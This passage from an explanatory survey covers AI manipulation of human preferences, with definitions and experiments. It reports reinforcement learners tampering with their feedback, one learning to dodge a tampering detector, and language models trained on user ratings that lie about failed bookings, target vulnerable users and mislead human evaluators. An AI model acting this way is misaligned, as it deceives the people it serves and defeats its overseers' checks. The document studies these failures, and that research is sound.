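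But a system with a short horizon can also miss later harms. Clickbait gets more engagement than news at first, but later makes users distrust the site. A system that plans only one step ahead always serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead stops because it predicts the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

An incentive to influence a person can appear and then disappear as the planning horizon grows. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested the system at 5 steps and at 20 would therefore miss the incentive.

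### What makes influence manipulation

People judge Diana's trainer and Bob's recommender differently because nudging looks like encouragement and the conspiracy content looks like manipulation. If designers could define manipulation, they could forbid it and allow everything else. Banning all deliberate influence would be simpler. But a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn faster is useful only if it changes what they believe, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that the ban would cover such a program.

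One possible criterion for manipulation is the influencer's *intent*. The EU's AI Act uses this criterion. Its ban on manipulative techniques covers those that a system uses "purposefully", as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains. *Characterizing Manipulation* says that a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to affect some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to test a neural network for intent in this sense. A feed may keep people scrolling for years when they would rather do something else, even if its designers never intended that and the program has no plan that anyone can find. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or asking only whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as the law of negligence does. Dropping intent altogether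 goes too far, since a system that tried random actions and once happened to mislead someone would count as a manipulator.

Philosophers have a more demanding account of manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Robert Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises a view it traces to Noggle, that manipulation is an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. On that view, liars manipulate because they know that the belief they are encouraging is false. But a cult recruiter who sincerely thinks that everyone ought to be terrified wouldn't count as manipulating people by frightening them, and neither would a recommender system with no view about what anyone ought to feel.

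Defining manipulation by its *covertness* avoids the question of what the influencer thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, on which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers the heating controller that lowers the temperature by a quarter of a degree a week, but not guilt trips, nagging or peer pressure, which are hard to miss. *Characterizing Manipulation* defends the criterion by arguing that someone who notices the influence is either persuaded, if they accept it, or coerced, if they don't. However, a man who visits his mother because she made him feel guilty wasn't coerced, because coercion takes away a person's other acceptable options and he still had some. The criterion is also too broad for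 AI, because hardly anyone understands how a recommender works, so nearly everything it does is covert to some degree.

A third approach looks at how the influence affects a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with persuasion by evidence that the person can scrutinise. Subliminal advertising would be the textbook case if it worked as it does in films. A strict reading of the definition excludes guilt trips, because they don't bypass reasoning completely. A looser reading includes a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients agree to it more readily than if they hear of a 10% fatality rate, even though the surgeon has to choose one framing or the other.

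Some defenders of nudges argue that because a choice has to be worded somehow, choosing the wording on purpose is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to push a job rival out of the door. Someone can also manipulate a listener who reasons well. For example, describing several real, recent crashes may be enough to keep a friend off a plane.

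The remaining candidate is what the person would *endorse*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. Much depends on the word "authentically", because Bob endorses his beliefs after his conversion, and Alice endorses her fast food. Asking the person beforehand would protect Bob, but Diana, when tired, would refuse the nudge, and a pupil who hates maths would refuse the tutor. Asking whether the influence did harm raises the same disagreement. For example, an opt-out organ donor form greatly increases registrations because people rarely bother to change a default. Some people call this a benefit and others an insult to autonomy.

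### Whether there is anything to define

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) suspects that the definitions fail because nothing in the world corresponds to the concept. Byrnes is looking for the concept's "True Name", a definition one could build into a powerful AI's goals without leaving gaps for the AI to exploit.

According to Byrnes, people intuitively treat a person's will as the uncaused starting point of their actions. They speak of manipulation when an action seems to trace back past that will to someone else's. If one person lies about what a button does and another presses it, the liar seems to be the real author of the act. But everyone's wants have causes, such as an empty stomach or a conversation last week. A system that modelled someone very well would trace all their wants to circumstances, including its own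 remarks, and would have little use for distinguishing influence that respects the person's will from influence that replaces it. The remaining distinction is largely one of approval, since people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

Byrnes considers ways to give the distinction a firmer basis and finds a problem with each. Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage the AI from even chatting with someone about the history of philosophy, and Byrnes objects that learning true facts also changes what people want.

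Designers could instead compare the person with an idealised copy who has unlimited time to reflect, and count influence as good if it moves the person towards the copy's conclusions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering. But the copy might go mad or never reach a stable conclusion, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to have such an abstract aim.

A third proposal is an AI that provides relevant information and doesn't care what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes finds this intuitive but rejects it because explaining something well requires aiming for a particular change in the listener's mind. Someone explaining a difficult idea has to notice the listener's confusion and keep trying until it clears. The AI would be trying to change beliefs, not wants, but changing a person's beliefs tends to change their wants too.

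In the comments, a reader argues that a True Name probably exists. A general problem-solver splits big problems into smaller ones and hands them to different parts of itself. If each part could do better by overwriting the goals of the others, the whole would never finish anything. The reader concludes that any working general intelligence must contain some solution to manipulation between its parts, which designers could perhaps borrow. Byrnes answers that human minds don't divide so neatly, and that people keep the larger goal in view while they work on a part. The reader replies that people often lose sight of it. The argument gives a reason to look for a definition but, as the reader admits, doesn't provide one.

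Byrnes's pessimism is also limited to a hypothetical AI whose motivation system is loosely modelled on the brain's and includes strong desires about outcomes. An AI could instead learn from people's overall judgements of which interactions are good, without a definition of manipulation. Byrnes expects this to fail for the brain-like design, because such an AI could gradually shift the judgements themselves, but declines to comment on language models.

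### Limits drawn from what people want to want

Many people have views about how their own wants should change. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. These *meta-preferences* could distinguish Diana's trainer from Bob's recommender if Diana is glad to be someone who responds to nudges. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent them directly, because its reward functions score steps in the world, not changes from one set of wants to another.

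The simplest proposal is to ask the person. *Characterizing Manipulation* suggests that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But the company may not like the answers, and meta-preferences can also change. Alice, for example, asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, then withdrew that instruction.

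Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the term more broadly, for constraints on how a system may change someone while it tries to improve their well-being. They propose five:

- *Inner coherence*: the system keeps conflict between someone's urges, goals, identity and values within a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, doesn't regret what happened.
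- *Bounded influence*: the person's wants stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors behind the person's wants don't grow.
- *Empowerment*: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it protects their future options.

Ruth's drug is a useful test. Once she takes it, she wants only one thing, so her wants don't conflict. She has no regrets at the end. The agent needn't have told her anything false. Empowerment matters most when the agent is unsure of her wants, and an addict's wants are easy to read. Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence, which Kanwal and Tran define using the distance $d$ between the average wants expected under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline $\pi_0$:

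$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B$$

Suppose the resident's favourite temperature would have stayed at 21°C, and the heating controller lowers that preference by a quarter of a degree a week. With $\delta_{\max}$ at one degree, the controller has to stop at 20°C, after four weeks. As written, this limit caps the gap between the actual preference and what it would have been, however slowly the gap opens, although the paper describes it as a cap on the *speed* of change. A taste that stays one degree below its old level for a year adds 52 to the sum limited by the total budget $B$, so over a long enough period any fixed budget rules out every lasting change, including welcome ones.

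The formula also compares averages, so it might show no change if an agent were equally likely to push a moderate user to either political extreme. Armstrong's answer-reversing robot similarly left the expected probabilities unchanged.

These are faults in a first sketch, and Kanwal and Tran say it leaves the distance, the limits and the baseline open. The baseline is the hardest to choose. They suggest that an educational program might use a human tutor as its baseline instead of no intervention, so that ordinary learning doesn't count against it. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate if someone's path already includes addiction or violence. The constraint would then stop a system from helping to end the addiction.

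Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, would make people's long-term control over their own lives an objective that the system must weigh separately from people's current intentions. They argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether an action reduces that control, because people can't foresee the effects well enough. The definition of manipulation would then depend on the judgement of the system it is supposed to restrain.

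### No perfect objective, but perhaps acceptable ones

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what an agent should maximise when a person's wants change. Cautious designers risk building an agent that does nothing, while designers who decide which kinds of influence are acceptable risk getting it wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still "cautiously optimistic". Even without a theory, people manage to help friends and children whose wants are changing, usually in ways that others find acceptable. Similarly, societies hold elections even though no method of combining votes has every property people would like.

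Byrnes considers the same comparison with people and finds it less comforting. People who become good at predicting how to change others' desires mostly use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that followed social norms but also wanted some outcome might gradually shift the norms towards that outcome and regard each step as helpful advice. If people show restraint partly because they predict one another badly, this is weak evidence that a system that predicts them well would show restraint too.

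The optimistic view is easier to defend for a system with one narrow job. The designers of a fitness app can side with energised Diana, and the designers of a news feed can side with natural Bob. A general assistant or a social network must use a single objective for both kinds of case, and for thousands more that its designers never considered. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build a system at all when inaction is the only policy that all of a person's possible selves would accept.

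## Simulations with small agents

Most of the results so far describe what an ideal agent would do. They don't show whether an ordinary learning program, which starts knowing nothing and improves by trial and error, would end up doing the same. Small simulations can test this because the designers write down the true goal, keep it where the program can't affect it, and compare it with the score that the program learns from.

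### The child and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues turned their example of a child choosing a career into a grid of 12 squares. The learner starts with money directly north of it and a stethoscope directly south. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the learner reaches tells it which goal is right. Until then, it gives each goal a weight of one half.

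The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each move, for every combination of square and belief about the goal. After each move, the program shifted the relevant estimate towards the reward it had just received plus the highest estimate for any move from the situation it had reached. A tenth of the time, it explored instead of making the move with the highest estimate. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

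The researchers compared this standard learner with a counterfactual one, built with the envelope construction. The counterfactual learner's goal is whatever the mother would have said if the learner had walked straight to her, and the researchers treated that as the true goal for both learners.

| What the parents will say | What the standard learner does | Value by its own count | True value | Counterfactual learner |
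|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | **9.9** |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | **0.9** |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | **5.0** |
| Both the same, but either answer equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

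In the first row, the mother gives the same answer in every episode, so asking her is pointless. But the standard learner's rule counts only answers the learner has received, so it takes four extra moves to get one. In the second row, asking would commit the learner to the doctor goal, which could earn it at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its half-weight on the banker goal and values the money at $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. In the third row, the learner asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and it then fetches the wrong object and ends up with −0.3.

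The learner went straight to the money because its estimated value for routes past a parent ended up lower. Nobody programmed it to avoid unwelcome answers, and its table doesn't represent a parent's mind. So the behaviour the theory predicts doesn't require planning or any concept of influence.

This still falls some way short of manipulating a person, because the parents always say what they would have said anyway, and the learner can only choose which parent to ask, if any. The comparison also favours the counterfactual learner, since the researchers defined the true goal using that learner's own rule.

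### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

A reward signal normally gives a program information about its current situation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot learns the shower's value only while in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

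In a simulation on a small grid, one square displayed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, while another displayed its true reward of 0.9. A Q-learning agent settled on the first square, with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward below 0.01.

Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which the program can also get feedback about situations other than its current one. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea, or learn the answer from stories about how people live. They prove that if at most $q$ situations distort the feedback, the program can learn the true rewards as long as it can check each situation from either one situation known to be safe or more than $2q$ different situations. In the second case, accurate reports outnumber false ones. If only the shower distorts feedback, checking from three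 situations is enough.

The proof needs some limit of this kind, because if any situation might distort feedback in any way, no program can do much better than the worst one. Limiting the number of distorting situations is reasonable for a faulty bathroom sensor, which distorts feedback only in the bathroom, but less reasonable for a person. Someone whom the robot has persuaded to approve of long showers will give the same answer wherever they are asked, so most of the reports may be false.

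The 2017 experiments tested quantilisation, not decoupling. In quantilisation, the program picks at random among the squares whose displayed reward passes a threshold. With four honest squares and one false one, quantilisation raised the true reward to between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one honest square, the true reward reached at most 0.38.

### Rating one action while taking another

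In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which takes the action a human overseer would rate highest. The overseer is supposed to consider an action's long-term consequences when rating it, which limits the agent to actions whose merits the overseer can see. In chess, for example, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good. But an overseer who rates carelessly will probably get a mediocre agent instead of a hostile one.

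A program that *learns* from approval has a further problem, because its actions are rated only after it takes them. If an action affected the rater, the rating is already corrupted when the program receives it.

The program could describe each action and wait for a rating before acting, but then a person would have to keep up with every step. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, their program draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, requests a rating for the other, and learns only from that rating.

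Their simplest example has an honest action that deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action that deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An ordinary approval learner sees 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled learner currently tampers with probability $p$. The average ratings it sees are

$$\text{honest action: } 1 + 10p \qquad\qquad \text{tampering action: } 0 + 10p$$

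The honest action comes out ahead by 1 whatever $p$ is, because the inflation is the same for both questions.

The results also depend on how the algorithm weights the ratings. When the program mostly tampers during training, it also mostly requests ratings of tampering, so those requests tend to coincide with inflated ratings. Uesato and colleagues correct for this in their Q-learning version by giving more weight to ratings of actions the program rarely asks about. With the correction, the program chose the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, only 15 runs met that standard, and no runs with ordinary approval learning did.

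The cancellation depends on tampering raising all ratings equally. If an assistant puts Ruth in such a good mood that she rates everything 10 points higher, decoupling removes the benefit. But the drug raises only her rating of being given more of the drug, and it lowers her rating of nursing courses. She then gives higher ratings when asked about the drug than when asked about courses, so the effects of tampering no longer cancel. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their proof excludes them. They suspect the method could still work if the program's chance of choosing such an action is small enough at every step, but they leave that to later research.

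### Blocks that stand for a person

In most simulations, the reward reaches the program through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world without such a channel. The program collects apples in a room where the distance between two blocks stores its feedback. Pushing one block falsifies the next reading, while pushing the other falsifies every reading after that.

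The blocks stand for a human who gives feedback. The motivating example is a personal assistant that could earn better ratings by getting its user hooked on addictive games, because a hooked user is easier to predict and so easier to please. Kumar and colleagues argue that a displaced block can represent either a false report or a real change in what the user wants, since the program receives the same number in both cases. This is true of what the program learns from, but judging the result requires a true goal, for which they use the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. The experiments therefore assume that those preferences are the ones that should count.

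Uesato and colleagues tested their method in this world. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, lay behind a door that opened when the program stood on a sensor, and taking that apple ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the program saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. For the approval learners, a neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human and did not check for tampering.

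| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | **6%** | **13.7** |
| Ordinary reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

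The table covers two training methods. In Q-learning, the program learns the value of each action, while in policy gradient it adjusts how likely it is to take each action. The program in the last row is the benchmark. It had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often feedback goes wrong without any incentive.

The ordinary learner went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The approval learners, which don't plan ahead, mostly gathered apples. But if they passed a block, they picked it up and threw it, then went back to gathering apples. Removing foresight stopped them from seeking out chances to tamper, and decoupling removed much of their incentive to tamper when they came across a chance.

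Short-sightedness therefore gives less protection when a single action can do more. In this world, each action is a small movement. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to choose among larger actions, such as instructions to other programs, and one of those could set off a long sequence of tampering.

The penalty in the second row failed in an instructive way. The researchers first trained a detector on labelled examples, and when they tried it on an ordinary learner it had never seen, it missed no tampering at all. Then they trained a new program with the detector's verdict as part of its reward. The program learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Designers who relied on the detector could have concluded that the problem was going away. (The rise from 78% to 84% means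 little, because ordinary learners varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.)

As far as its authors knew, this was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in programs controlled by neural networks. The programs needed roughly 100 million steps of experience and feedback from an approver that never tired and was nearly always right, which no human could provide.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues returned to short-sighted learning from approval with a method called MONA. In one of their tests, a camera watches a program move blocks in a grid world, and the designers want the program to score with only one block. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the program to obstruct the camera first and then score twice, but MONA did not. Obstructing the camera earns no reward by itself, so a program that gets no credit for later rewards isn't trained to do it. Across their experiments,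 even noisy approval worked well, but multi-step cheating could return when the approval depended on how an action had turned out. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, which is how the approval learners in REALab cheated when a block was within reach.

### Recommenders that move their users' tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes change, unlike those of the parents in the grid. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and a user gets more out of items that lie in the same direction. All the users start near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender shows a selection, the user picks something, and the user's taste moves a little towards whatever they expect the recommender to keep offering. This rule for changing tastes comes from an economic model in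 which people partly choose convenient preferences.

The designers also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle. Users there more often choose what suits them, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people to those parts.

In one study, researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the current step and another to maximise it over the whole sequence. They then scored the items users had picked in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random.

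| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Whole sequence, penalised | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The far-sighted recommender moved users away from their starting points and gathered them in one region of the circle. These users were the most engaged, but the items they chose had slightly negative value by their original tastes. Ruth's drug plan had the same pattern, but here a learning algorithm found it. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less.

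The penalised recommenders received equal credit for all three scores. For the far-sighted one, this raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05, though some of that improvement is unsurprising because the recommender was now trying to maximise the total. Its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it. They also concede that the penalty would discourage some harmless changes of taste, because it applies to any departure from its two reference points.

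The researchers say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting has this property. They placed the predictable regions on the circle and wrote the rule by which tastes follow the feed. The parent grid and REALab have the same limitation, since their designers built both the route to a higher score and the stand-in for the human. The experiments show that common learning algorithms will take such a route when it exists and increases their reward. Finding out how often real people provide such a route, and how far they can be influenced, would require studying people.

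Carroll and colleagues took a step towards answering these questions by testing whether a recommender's designers could do without the hand-written rule. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated sequences that recorded only what users saw and what they picked, as a real company's logs would. They then trained recommenders against this learned model and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised recommender's total was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one, so the learned model was good enough for training. It was less accurate for evaluation, estimating the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, although it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

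That check was possible only because the simulation recorded its users' tastes. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to clicks. On a real platform, nobody could look up users' tastes to check whether that assumption, or the penalty based on it, was right.

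## Training experiments with language models

The learners in the parent grid and in REALab had virtually no goals, only tables and weights that training adjusted to raise their scores. Training changes language models in much the same way, which raises an objection to applying the theory to them. In the theory's formulas, an agent takes the action that maximises some quantity (the "arg max"), but training doesn't guarantee that a model maximises reward, observed utility or any other single quantity. If a model doesn't, proofs about what maximisers do to people may not apply to it.

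### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. The robot's network is processing litter and bins at that moment, so each press strengthens habits of spotting litter and picking it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot hasn't had any. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press more and clean less. If by then it cares about clean floors, it has a reason to leave the button alone. The robot would be reasoning like an observation-utility agent, though nobody designed it to be one.

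Turner argues that training selects for wanting reward no more strongly than for anything else that goes with reward. This is a response to the objection that training selects for high reward, and so for systems that want it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also favours systems that head for red objects. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes but didn't produce animals that care about doing so. Turner grants that AIXI would seize the button, but only because Hutter defined AIXI as a reward-maximiser.

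Demski accepts that reinforcement learners are not by definition reward seekers, but argues that feedback can't train a model out of trying to work out what raters will reward. Feedback removes a bad tendency only if that tendency sometimes earns less than a better one. A model that tries to work out what raters will reward and an equally competent model that tries to help people both do well when the raters judge correctly. When the raters make a mistake, the first model does at least as well as the second, and often better.

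Turner's answer depends on the system coming to care about diamonds before it knows that a training process exists. Later training may then have almost nothing left to change. Demski tentatively doubts that the order of the evidence matters so much in deep networks, especially language models.

Turner has since conceded that language models may differ from the litter robot. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have the thoughts that the robot lacked, and reinforcement learning could strengthen them. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Writing a program that hard-codes the answers to its tests doesn't count as this behavior, because the model has only found an unintended way to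 pass. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment that used a curriculum meant to lead a model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

If misleading people earns good ratings, training can make a model more likely to mislead them, whether or not its reasoning involves ratings. Human manipulation can therefore arise whichever account of the model's motives is correct.

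### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model trained on user feedback learns to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. This method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, while the usual method needs someone to compare two answers to the same prompt. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. They used the updated model in the next round.

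Language models also played the users. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the ratings in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini gave them in the fourth, where Llama's behaviour wasn't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the material for 128,000 different starting prompts.

| Setting | Starting prompts | Exchanges per conversation | What pleased the user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
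| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | 1 | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, violence or theft, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | 12,800 | 2 | Hearing nothing about an error | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | 2 | Having tried the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user into trying it |
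| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agreement | Agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. The algorithm only selects the best-rated replies among those the model happens to produce, and has no special means of searching for better strategies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

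In the booking setting, the simulated user reports without seeing what happened, like the resident whom the heating controller persuades that the room was warm. The theory of feedback from people who see only part of the record predicts this result. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly exploits urges and opinions that the user already has. The advice setting is closest to the drug example, because the model changes what the user does and therefore how the user feels when it's time to give a rating. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

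### Targeting the few who can be influenced

Not everyone in a therapy conversation would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made most users in that setting reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice.

In a hypothetical example of why training favours this, a vulnerable user rates encouragement 1 and sound advice −1, and everyone else gives the opposite ratings.

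| What the model does | Average rating with 2% vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Encourages nobody | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | **1.00** |

The last policy gains only 0.04 per conversation over the harmless one, but the ratings include no penalty for it. In the actual experiments, the effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group got smaller.

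The model could tell the groups apart because each prompt included background on the user. For the vulnerable users, Claude had written traits suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The result also held when the prompts didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so any difference that the model can detect between the groups may be enough to produce it.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, chance of seeing none of theirs. Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also failed to reveal the behaviour, since models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

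### Safety data and automatic judges

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour in two ways. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, harmful replies in the therapy setting fell very little. Benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer relying on them would have thought the safety data had worked.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything rated above 2 removed. They also tried training against the vetoed replies instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best, and combining two that helped didn't always reduce it further.

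In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The model then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The judge didn't catch this, and a user would find it harder to notice than a missing ticket. Soares and colleagues predicted in 2015 that an agent with an incentive to mislead would look for methods that a penalty's definition doesn't cover. In this experiment, the model arrived at such a method through random variation and selection, with no sign that it was looking for one.

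The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge often didn't detect the problem. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them consistently by training on borderline cases that the judge had passed.

### What simulated users leave out

The researchers' instructions determine what a simulated user approves of. In the advice setting, they gave users a good experience after doing the harmful thing, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They argue that the targeting result needs only a few people whose ratings reward harm, and it is hard to believe that no such people exist. This establishes that real users could reward harmful behaviour in this way, but not how strong the signal would be among millions of careless or random ratings,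 or how far a chatbot could influence a real person.

The simulations also end after one or two exchanges, so the simulated users never experience consequences such as arriving at an airport without a ticket or regretting a relapse a month later. Users of a real service might express some of that regret in their ratings, though perhaps too late for the algorithm to connect it with the conversation that caused it. The researchers didn't repeat the work with real users, partly because encouraging people to harm themselves would be unethical.

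Because the conversations are short, the results also provide limited evidence about planning. Most of the learned behaviour is rewarded immediately, so a model with no foresight could learn it. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, learning became unstable and harm didn't increase noticeably. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't test that.

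The researchers also gave a trained model a private scratchpad, which it hadn't had during training. In its notes, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the prompt, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that reason. In rare cases it stated a harmful motive outright. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so although the notes resemble a plan, they could equally be excuses the model wrote to fit replies it already tended to give.

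### Real evaluators, and a disputed result

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters each, either answered a question about a long story and argued for the answer, or wrote a program. For the stories, the researchers trained with a reward model, which imitates human ratings. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

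Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the full story. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. The judges earned bonuses for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
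|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. When answering questions about the stories, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The programs they wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. A detector that was almost perfect at catching a planted fault in another model did no better than chance on these models.

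Other researchers often cited the paper as evidence that *standard* training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the average story had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The program gave the reward model none of the story. In a rerun of the original set-up, the language model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Since neither model could identify the right answers, training could do little except make the arguments sound more convincing.

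Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so the missing text can't account for the whole difference.

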